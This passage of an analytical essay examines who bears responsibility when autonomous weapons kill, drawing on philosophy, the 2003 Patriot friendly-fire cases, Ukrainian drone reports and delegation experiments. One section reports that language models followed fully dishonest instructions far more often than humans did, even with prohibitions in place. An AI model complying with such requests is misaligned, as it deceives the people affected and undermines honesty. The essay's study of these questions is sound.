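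Shells that miss tend to land near the aiming point, so the colonel can protect a village by aiming well away from it. Software, however, makes mistakes wherever something resembles a target. A colonel who accepts that risk therefore needs to know what the software mistakes for a target, where those things are, and how often it errs. If nobody can supply this information, the colonel is accepting an unknown risk, which may be reckless and so add to the colonel's responsibility.

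*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, claims that Sparrow's argument rests on something incoherent and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. One way to support this charge is to argue that if the machine in his example decides in the full sense to bomb the surrendering soldiers, it can be responsible, and otherwise the bombing was a malfunction that raises the usual questions about faulty weapons. Sparrow answers that there is a grey area between the two, and that children show it is real. But a child's mind is developing toward full responsibility, and the existence of such a stage in people is weak evidence for one in software.

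The reply about risk does not cover cases where the risk was well understood and worth taking. In such a case, neither the colonel nor anyone else did anything wrong. Someone must still explain the deaths, but no one is to blame. This is a responsibility gap if a wrong occurred and a misfortune if none did, and it is doubtful that a machine without moral understanding can commit a wrong.

### Sharing responsibility

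Sparrow considers separately whether the programmer, the commander or the machine can be held responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves the problem because it distributes responsibility among many people. On this view, responsibility can still be assigned when no single candidate can bear all of it.

The idea of shared responsibility fits the tanker strike well if several people each made a small mistake. An engineer left out pictures of water tankers, a tester noticed and wrote an unclear warning, and the colonel skimmed it. None of them caused the deaths alone, but each can answer for a part. Each person's responsibility also need not shrink as more people are involved, since two soldiers who plan a murder together are each fully responsible for it.

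But if ten people all acted reasonably, there is no fault to share among them. For such cases, someone might hold the army itself responsible, rejecting the idea that only individuals can fill the gap. An army can be at fault even when none of its members is. For example, one office might have known that the software had never encountered a water tanker, while another knew that villagers collected water on that road at dawn. Neither had reason to suspect a problem, but an army that organised its information properly would have put the two facts together.

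An army can explain, apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures, which covers much of what Sparrow thinks people owe the dead. But it can suffer punishment only through its members, so it fails the test he uses to deny that a machine can be responsible. Anyone who accepts collective responsibility therefore has to drop or weaken Sparrow's claim that responsibility requires the capacity to suffer.

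A commander could also agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. Sparrow's principle seems to allow this, since it requires that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". Command already involves this kind of accountability, but the agreement would not justify punishment. A colonel who volunteers to go to prison for an unforeseeable error is still innocent of it, and Sparrow thinks punishing the colonel would be a grave injustice.

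Another reply accepts that there are gaps but denies that they are always serious. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Suppose one weapon would kill ten civilians in a campaign, with an identifiable person to blame for each death, and another would kill four, with nobody to blame. Choosing the first would mean six more deaths for the sake of having someone to blame. Sparrow could answer that prosecutions prevent more deaths in the long run, but that is an empirical claim, and he offers no evidence for it. His later paper, *Robots and respect* (2016), considers the ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting in specific settings.

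### Tracking and tracing

All these replies leave open how much control a person needs. Campaigners and governments had called for meaningful human control without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions that designers can build into a system:

- **Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
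- **Tracing** requires that it always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

The second condition requires that the person to whom a result is traced understand the system, so a name in a log is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people who cannot appreciate what the system can really do may lack meaningful control, even if their actions contribute substantially to the result.

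Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who also inspired Matthias's notion of control, so the two sides disagree about fairly little. Matthias infers that people have lost control of a system because they can no longer predict its actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this inference. If a system reliably responds to the right reasons, people can control it without predicting each action, much as a commander relies on a good lieutenant. This also undercuts Sparrow's claim that a commander is responsible only for choices that the order determined.

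The two conditions handle some cases better than the idea of a human in the loop. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but not in control. An aircraft with a jammed radio could still satisfy the tracking condition if it held fire whenever it detected a crowd. The aircraft in the tanker strike fails that condition because its software responded neither to the water in the tankers nor to any reason for sparing the people around them.

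The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. A weapon could respond perfectly to the wishes of a colonel who does not care about villagers. The word "moral" is presumably there to exclude this, but then the weapon must respond to the reasons a colonel *ought* to have, and somebody has to decide what those are before programming them. Tracking is also a matter of degree, since every weapon misses some relevant facts, and the two conditions do not specify how many it may miss.

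Tracing responsibility can fail even when everyone involved is on record, because there may be no one, engineer or colonel, who understands both the software and the mission. For a delegated attack, the trace should end with someone who knows how the weapon tends to fail in the kind of place where it will fly. If no such person exists, the army learns before launch that it is not ready to use the weapon there. This early warning is the account's main strength. The account is better at preventing gaps in responsibility than at assigning blame after an army has ignored it.

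### Five tasks compared

A single mission contains tasks that raise different problems, but Matthias and Sparrow both write as if a machine as a whole had more or less autonomy. The following comparison of typical cases shows how the problems differ between tasks.

| Task | What the commander could foresee | Time from order to effect | Who could intervene | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
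| Flying a route | The path and the usual faults | Minutes to hours | The operator, while the link works | Planned and actual positions |
| Searching an area | The area and pattern, but not what is there | Hours | The operator, while the link works | The track and the images |
| Identifying objects | The kinds of error that tests revealed | Seconds after detection | Anyone who checks before acting | The image, label and confidence, often without a reason |
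| Choosing and engaging targets | The type of target, but not which one or who is nearby | Seconds to hours | Someone with a working link and enough time | Whatever the weapon transmitted or brought home |
| Replanning a long mission | The purpose and limits, but not the later plans | Days to weeks | Nobody between reports | The successive plans, if the machine stores them |

When a machine's task is to fly a route, the ordinary ways of assigning responsibility still work with little difficulty. If the aircraft hits a barn, an investigator can compare the planned path with the actual one and look for a bad map, a broken sensor or a skipped check.

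A search can do harm by missing something. If the software reports that a valley is empty and a patrol is ambushed there, the commander relied on a report that was hard to check, because even if the images show the enemy, someone has to examine hours of them to find out. The commander could at least have foreseen that no search detects everything and asked how much this one usually misses.

Automating identification but not engagement may be less safe than it seems. A person still decides whether to fire, but may have no independent view of the target. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot who fires has decided very little. An army that has a person fire but automates everything that person sees has moved the responsibility problem to identification instead of solving it.

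Responsibility is not always hardest to assign when a machine chooses and engages targets. Nobody has time to check each shot from a ship's Phalanx gun, but the crew can make up for that by knowing roughly what it will shoot at. In a slower attack, a person watching a live picture can make up for poor foresight. The colonel had neither good foresight nor a live picture, because the estimate of who would be on the road was nearly eight hours old and the link was down. A munition that explodes also destroys any data it has not transmitted, which may leave investigators with the least evidence about the attacks that most need explaining.

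When a machine replans during a long mission, its commander is less able to foresee what it will do and to intervene, even if the machine is unarmed. Suppose an undersea vehicle reconsiders its plan every six hours for three weeks and reports every 48 hours. It makes 84 planning decisions, eight of them between one report and the next. The commander approved the original plan, but by the second week a series of small changes, each sensible when the software made it, may have taken the vehicle into another country's waters. It is fair to hold the commander responsible for setting the limits badly or ignoring the reports. If the limits were good and the reports unremarkable, it is much less clear what the commander should have done differently.

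Devitt, the Australian researcher who proposed directives that commanders approve in advance, also treats time as central. She separates the problems of very fast systems, very slow ones, and many systems acting at once. She proposes letting people experience the machine's decisions at a human pace before the mission. A simulator can slow down a cyber defence that acts in a fraction of a second, or compress weeks of undersea surveillance into an afternoon. This should help commanders foresee more, but only in situations that somebody thought to simulate.

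She also suggests that logbooks leave out uneventful stretches and highlight changes, as happens with the Bluebottle, an uncrewed vessel that monitors the ocean. People are more likely to read a short log, but it can miss an error that grows gradually. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was off course for more than a day before it ran aground, and such a log might have shown nothing for most of that time. An army should therefore keep the full record for investigators, even if the commander reads only the summary.

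### Weapons that keep learning

The hardest case is a weapon whose software changes after its final tests. Most AI systems are static, meaning that they learn from a fixed set of data before the army uses them. Continually learning systems keep updating from new data in service. In this respect, Matthias's argument applies to fewer machines than its popularity suggests. A static image classifier may be as hard to inspect as he feared, but testers can examine the same version that the army will use.

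In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026), Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, discusses two recent autonomous attacks in Ukraine. In one, a Ukrainian developer said that drones cut off from their communications had used on-board AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. The other is the Russian drone strike that killed three civilians in July 2026. Areej points out that neither attack is known to have involved continual learning, in which software adapts to battlefield data, but she worries about what would happen if weapons like these could also learn.

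She argues that certification would lose much of its force because it covers a particular system in particular conditions at one time. An enemy could also feed the weapon misleading data. Suppose the aircraft's software learns from the results of its own attacks, and the enemy begins to carry fuel in tankers painted like water tankers. The aircraft hits several, each burns fiercely, and the software raises its estimate that such tankers are military. Every update follows correctly from the evidence, but a week later the aircraft attacks a real water tanker outside a village.

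In this story, the engineers' method worked, the testers reported accurately on the version they had, and the colonel read the report. The enemy deserves some blame for the disguise, but did not choose the target. If ten aircraft learn separately, they may end up running ten different programs, each with an unknown error rate, all flying based on one test. Unless each aircraft saves a copy of its software when it attacks, later updates may overwrite the version investigators need to examine.

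A weapon that keeps learning in flight comes closer to creating a real responsibility gap than any static weapon does. But somebody still decided to let the software keep learning. The army could have collected the data during missions, updated the software on the ground and tested the new version before the next launch. Each version would then be a static weapon with its own test results. If the army instead allowed learning in flight without limits, whoever approved this took a risk that nobody could estimate, and can fairly be held responsible for it.

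This solution is harder to maintain in war. Sparrow predicted that once one country fields weapons that need no human oversight, others will have a powerful incentive to follow. Weapons that keep learning in the field could create the same incentive. If the enemy changes its camouflage every few days and testing takes two weeks, the tested version is always out of date, and using it may also endanger civilians. Matthias's claim that society cannot do without learning machines would then be more plausible for weapons than it first appears. An army could still limit what the software may learn, for example by letting it update its routes but not its criteria for identifying targets.

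### How much did the person contribute?

Two researchers at Tel Aviv University have tried to measure the human part in such decisions. The model in Douer and Meyer (2018), *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, takes a weapon that classifies each object as a target or not, and a person who then chooses to engage or hold. The score is the share of uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once somebody knows the machine's output:

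responsibility score = *H*(*X* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

Here *X* is the person's choice and *Y* is the machine's classification. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the entropy of the choice once the classification is known. The score is 0 if the person always follows the machine, because no uncertainty about the choice remains, and 1 if the person's choices are unrelated to the machine's output.

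Suppose engaging and holding are equally common. The uncertainty about the choice is then exactly 1 bit, so only the top of the fraction needs working out. If the person departs from the machine's advice in a proportion *p* of cases, equally often in either direction, the score is:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If the person departs in 10 percent of cases, the score is 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469, or about 47 percent. At 1 percent, it is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 8 percent. The score rises steeply at first because even occasional departures make the person's choice noticeably harder to predict.

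The score also depends on how common targets are. If the machine recommends engaging only 10 percent of the time, a person who departs from its advice 1 percent of the time, whether the advice is to engage or not, scores about 16 percent instead of 8. The person is no more independent, but the choice is less uncertain to begin with, so the same rate of departure accounts for a larger share of that uncertainty.

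In the weapon example, the score depends largely on how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from similar objects. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, a rational person's score falls below 20 percent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. The score is the same whether the person is in the loop or on it, because the model ignores time pressure. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading. An army can satisfy them with a person who has almost no influence on what happens.

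People do not behave quite as rationally as the model assumes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants classified objects with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with participants' measured influence and with how responsible they felt, except for participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. These participants relied on the system too little, and so took on more responsibility than was good for the result.

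A low score means that the person had little independent influence, on average, over many decisions. The formula counts departures from the machine whether or not they were wise, so a low score is not evidence that the person behaved well. An operator who approves every strike without looking scores 0. So does an attentive operator who checks every strike against separate evidence and happens to agree with an excellent machine each time. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 1.

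Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that the responsibility measure also cannot be applied to a single event. For that purpose, they add one measure of how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and another of how reasonable the chosen action was. In their worked example, a warning system reports a "signal", which for a weapon would mean a target. The chance that the warning is right is 72 percent on the system's evidence alone, but only 8 percent when combined with the person's own observation. The person rejects the warning, which turns out to have been correct. By these measures, the person supplied 79 percent of the information, and the decision was entirely reasonable even though it led to a loss.

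In the reverse case, a low average score does not excuse the operator. Suppose an operator with the same information always follows the machine, and so attacks. The operator's average score is 0, but the reasonableness of this attack is also practically 0, because the operator had strong evidence against it and did not act on that evidence. The operator had a chance to influence the outcome but habitually did not use it.

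Even the measure of reasonableness depends on the value someone assigns to each outcome. The worked example gives a missed signal a value of −20, a false alarm −10, and either correct answer +10. With those values, attacking is the better choice whenever the object has more than a 40 percent chance of being a target. That threshold might suit a ship under missile attack, but it would be shocking for a road outside a village. An investigator who used the measure would have to defend the values before relying on the result.

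The score is more useful before an accident than after one. If an army calculates that its operators will score 8 percent, it can find out why. They may have only ten seconds per decision, or see only the picture the machine has already labelled. Giving them more time or a separate camera would let them contribute something of their own. If the army leaves the job as it is and a strike goes wrong, some responsibility shifts from an operator who had no real opportunity to notice the error to the people who designed the job. The calculation is unreliable for a weapon that keeps learning, though, because it depends on both person and machine behaving consistently over time.

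## Who gets the blame when delegation goes wrong?

An operator with little influence over a machine's decision may still be the most visible person when that decision kills someone. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side within two weeks, killing three airmen. British and American investigators examined both incidents, and their findings can be used to compare who had control with who got the blame.

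### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft on their radar screen, marked with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It was coming straight at them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

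According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers display their conclusions as icons. The crew therefore saw a classification rather than the aircraft itself. The Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry found many reasons why the classification was wrong and why nobody caught the error. Its published summary does not name anyone at fault, so the right-hand column below is an inference about who could have prevented each problem.

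| What contributed | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the known Iraqi threat | Whoever set the criteria |
| Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms | The Army's trainers |
| The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace | The planners of the deployment |
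| Nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used | The battery and its headquarters |
| The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and gave the aircrew no warning | The designers of the equipment |
| The return procedures took no account of where the Patriots were | The airspace planners |
| The crew fired instead of waiting | The crew |

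The Board also listed "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.

It is hard to blame the crew for firing. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the aircraft had been a missile, waiting could have killed them, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew. Nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

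Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF. An encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement, so this explanation is true but incomplete, and it puts the fault in the victims' aircraft. The same day, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin gave Parliament a broader account, saying that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the arrangement in *Patriot Wars*. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, but crews put their launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

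On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's onboard seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

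The safeguard that commanders added after the Tornado incident had changed the meaning of an ordinary order. When the launchers were in automatic mode, "ready" meant "fire". The director couldn't tell this from the wording of his own order, so he needed to know which mode the launchers were in.

Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's account. In the summary, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and reported it to the command centre, which recorded it as one. Another battery, closer to the front, then made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two launches.

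It matters for blame whether the director decided to kill based on bad information by ordering a launch, or gave an order to prepare and unintentionally set off a launch through a mistake about the controls. The reports that seemed to confirm each other may have been weak evidence, because batteries with similar radars and software can make the same error for the same reason.

The accounts of discipline do not match either. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. But in December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigation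 had found violations of standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details. Perhaps a senior officer rejected the board's recommendation, but neither account confirms this.

White's father, an Air Force veteran, said he did not hold "these young men" responsible. The Air Force meanwhile took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This was a severe restriction, but it did not establish who had been at fault.

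### Decisions made years earlier

The Patriot's automation was badly suited to the conditions its crews were working in. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate system produces dangerous errors. If it mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, the screens would show about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the "missiles" would be friendly aircraft.

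The Board found that the system operated largely automatically, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The encrypted IFF system had also performed very poorly. The Board said it was not surprised, since training exercises had already revealed the problem, but was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

The Army knew about other weaknesses. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army had handled the system's human side, reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully correct this, and operators' training did not cover it. Units also put inexperienced people in key positions. In a July 2003 briefing, the Army acknowledged that some of the skills officers needed to keep track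 of the airspace had atrophied over 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

Hawley warns against laying too much blame on the operators, who did largely what the Army had taught them to do. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he had an interest in showing that he was right. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry independently criticised the training and the software, and Hawley quotes the Army's own board as concluding that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

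If these findings are right, the people with the most control over the outcome included those who approved the software, shortened the training and sent a battery to war without its communications equipment. No public account reports that any of them faced consequences. They made these decisions over many years, and each decision may have looked reasonable at the time, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for three deaths.

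### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had only limited control over the system. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and managers had tolerated a recurring fault in the pipes. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a stall.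 The manufacturer already knew these sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, though not yet on that aircraft.

Elish traces the misplaced blame partly to how authorities certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Any failure after that looks like the pilot's, even if people are known to be bad at taking over suddenly. The same reasoning could apply to a weapon certified on the assumption that an operator will notice and stop a wrongful attack.

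Elish does not claim that operators are wrongly blamed in every accident. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses. Its technicians could not tell that anything was wrong, and the press and the courts looked to the manufacturer. After months of inquiry, investigators had found the fault before most people heard of the accidents. Elish expects misplaced blame especially just after a highly publicised accident, when there is a visible operator and little reliable information.

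The Patriot case fits her idea only in part. The recommended reprimand fits best, because the board wanted to punish the person who had the last chance to stop the missile after a long series of failures by others. But the official inquiries did not treat the technology as faultless, and Central Command said nobody deserved discipline. Neither the operators nor anyone above them absorbed the blame.

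Calling an operator a moral crumple zone also requires an independent judgment of how much control the operator had. Without one, any criticism of an operator can look like misplaced blame. The tactical director had limited control, but he could have aborted the missile, and it is fair to ask whether he had enough information to do so. He would be a moral crumple zone if investigators blamed him more than his opportunity to intervene justified, or if they blamed only him and ignored the people who had set up the system.

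A more recent naval inquiry criticised both the commander and the institution. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* had fired at two American jets over the Red Sea, hitting one, whose crew ejected, and missing the other. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the investigators found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation, but they also pointed to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

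### Two reports from Ukraine

The Patriot investigators had wreckage, recorded flight data and witnesses from both armies. Two more recent attacks in Ukraine left much less evidence, though many commentators cite them to show that machines now choose whom to kill.

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, described a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, citing New Scientist, reports that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked whatever their software recognised in a set area. Operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones sent afterwards found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

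The story may be true, but so far it rests on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who was not at the test and heard about it from others. He attributed the test to a Ukrainian unit that he did not name, according to Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*. Nobody has published footage of the attack or other direct evidence of what the drones did, as 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes. Any recording of the bodies by the piloted drones would show that soldiers had died there, but not what killed them. Near the front, it could have been artillery or an ordinary drone. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the subject. He sells automated drones and has said he would like to remove the human confirmation that Ukrainian rules require.

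The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better. Investigators found an Nvidia chip and cameras in the wreckage of the Russian drone that killed three civilians there in July 2026, but apparently no antenna for communicating with an operator. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded the drone had guided itself. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), drawing on The New York Times, identifies the chip as a Jetson Orin, a commercial product suited to running image-recognition software on small devices.

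These parts are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, provided that the antenna was never fitted, rather than burned or broken off. They are weaker evidence about who chose the target. A chip and a camera can recognise landmarks along a route a person planned, or search for anything that looks like a fuel tank. Only the software or the mission instructions would show which of these the drone was doing.

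The published accounts differ on who chose the target. In Help Net Security's account, people sent the drone toward the area and the AI reportedly selected the object to attack. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's account, people programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The target was largely their choice if they entered the station's position, but they left much more to the software if they entered only "fuel tanks" and a wide area.

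| | Bakhmut | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | A developer who was not present | Investigators who examined the wreckage |
| Physical evidence made public | None that links the deaths to the drones | A chip, cameras and apparently no antenna |
| What it supports | Very little on its own | That the drone probably had no operator link |
| What rests on people's claims | That the drones found and killed the soldiers | That software chose the object to attack |
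| Person who authorised the launch | Not publicly identified | Not publicly identified |

In neither case does the missing link remove human responsibility, since somebody launched the drones knowing, or able to find out, that nobody could call them back. But to identify that person and judge what they did, an investigator would need more than the wreckage:

- the launch order, with the name and authority of whoever gave it
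- the instructions loaded into the drone, including the area, the types of target and how certain the software had to be before attacking
- the software itself and any images that it stored
- the test results, and proof of who had read them
- records of other weapons fired in the area at the time

The order matters most for deciding whom to question, and the test results for deciding whether that person was reckless. A chip from the wreckage may contain the instructions, but it will not show who approved them or what that person knew about the risks. Investigators need documents or witnesses from the military that launched the drone to establish that, and in Zaporizhzhia that is the enemy's military.

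The launch at Bakhmut might have broken a rule regardless of what the drones hit, because Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. If that prohibition was already in force, an investigator could ask who had permitted an exception without reconstructing any of the software's decisions. РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* adds that Kokhanovskyy's present company had no connection with the test, so even the maker of the software remains unidentified.

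### Whom do people blame?

Elish's accidents suggest that people blame the nearest human too much, but participants in an experiment with an imaginary weapon partly excused the humans who worked with it and were quite willing to hold the machine itself morally responsible. The experiment, reported in Kneer and Christen's *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a case based on Sparrow's aircraft, the autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants also had a strong inclination to see wrongdoing punished.

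Blaming an aircraft achieves nothing, and if the public also partly excuses the commander, there may be less pressure to investigate the decision to launch.

The experiment and Elish's cases may both be right, because they involve different situations. Survey participants are told what happened, including that the machine made the decision. After a real accident, people often learn first that an operator was present and failed to act. An army might therefore shield its commanders from blame by emphasising a weapon's independence, or expose its operators to blame by emphasising the human on the loop. An experiment could test this hypothesis by giving people the same accident with different descriptions of who was in control.

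Survey answers are also a poor guide to what a court or a board of inquiry would do. Participants decide in minutes, with no consequences for anyone, whereas a board hears from witnesses and has to give reasons.

### Do people who delegate feel responsible?

Officers who feel responsible for a machine's actions are more likely to check them, so armies have reason to care whether officers feel responsible, as well as whether they are. Salatino, Prével and colleagues studied this sense of responsibility in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. They made some decisions alone, some with an AI that favoured attacking and some with a more cautious one.

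The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when either AI was involved. Researchers can also measure people's sense of control indirectly by asking them to estimate the delay between their action and its result, which tends to seem shorter when they feel they caused the result. By this kind of measure, the cadets' sense of control was stronger in the morally difficult cases. People may therefore sense that they caused something while also saying they are less responsible for it.

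Giving orders also seems to distance people from the harm they cause. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues let participants earn money by having another person receive painful electric shocks. Brain regions involved in empathy were less active when participants gave or passed on the order than when they delivered the shock themselves. In a second experiment, participants felt about as much control whether they gave an order or passed one on, and whether a human or a robot carried it out. Replacing a human subordinate with a robot may therefore matter less than giving an order in the first place.

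Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*, had military personnel give shocks either freely or on an experimenter's orders. Working in a strict hierarchy was associated with a weaker sense of control, even when people chose freely, but trained officers had a stronger one. The study compared different groups at one time, so it cannot establish that training caused the difference. Armies might instead select officers who already feel more responsible.

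None of these experiments involved a commander giving a machine a goal and waiting for days. The cadets received advice but made each decision themselves, so their position was closer to the Patriot crew's than to that of a colonel who has sent an aircraft out overnight. If people feel less responsible even when they make the final choice, the colonel may well feel less responsible still, but nobody has shown this with long missions.

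### Cheating by setting a goal

Delegation can also change what people ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In most of the studies, people observed die rolls and reported the numbers. Higher reported numbers earned more money, so people could gain by lying.

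Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do the reporting, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it:

- With explicit rules, they specified what the machine should report for each number on the die.
- With training data, they chose examples of honest or dishonest reporting for the machine to learn from.
- With a goal, they set how far the machine should favour accuracy or profit.

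About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That fell to about 75 percent when they delegated the reporting using explicit rules, and to 12 to 16 percent when they could delegate it by setting a goal.

A likely explanation is that a goal lets people avoid spelling out the lie. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write something like "when the die shows two, report six", while someone who asks for profit can get the same false report without writing anything false. The difference appeared whether participants had to delegate or could choose to, so dishonest people's preference for using a machine cannot fully explain it.

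The researchers also had people instruct large language models and other humans in ordinary language. People did not always request more cheating from the models than from humans, but the models were far more likely than humans to follow fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

These results should worry anyone who gives a weapon a goal. An officer under pressure might tell the software to stop as much fuel as possible and accept less certainty about targets. The weapon could then destroy some water tankers, though the officer never ordered that and no officer would. Unlike a human subordinate, who might ask what the order meant for civilians, a machine might simply carry it out.

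The dice experiment is good evidence that the form of an instruction can change how honestly people behave, because participants differed mainly in the form they were given. It cannot show how large the effect would be in an army. Participants could gain a little money and harmed nobody in particular, whereas an officer risks killing people, breaking the law and losing a career. Lawyers, written rules and superiors who may read the order could make officers more careful, but pressure to get results or fear for their own soldiers could tempt them much more than a small payment would.

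The participants also lacked soldiers' training and experience. West Point cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong AI advice, so a result found in civilians may differ in size or even direction among soldiers. A better test would have officers plan the same simulated strike, with half giving explicit rules for each type of vehicle and half setting only a goal. Researchers could then compare how much risk to civilians each group accepted, and how responsible its members felt when they learned whom the software had hit.

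## What rules and safeguards keep a person answerable?

An officer can give a weapon a goal without stating how much risk to civilians it may take. A military can make that choice harder to hide by requiring the officer to set limits, sign for them and keep a record. These requirements add little to the existing legal duties in an attack, but after an incident they can provide evidence of what people knew and decided.

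### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense rewrote Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. For example, a crew with seconds to stop a missile has less time to deliberate than a colonel on the evening before a raid.

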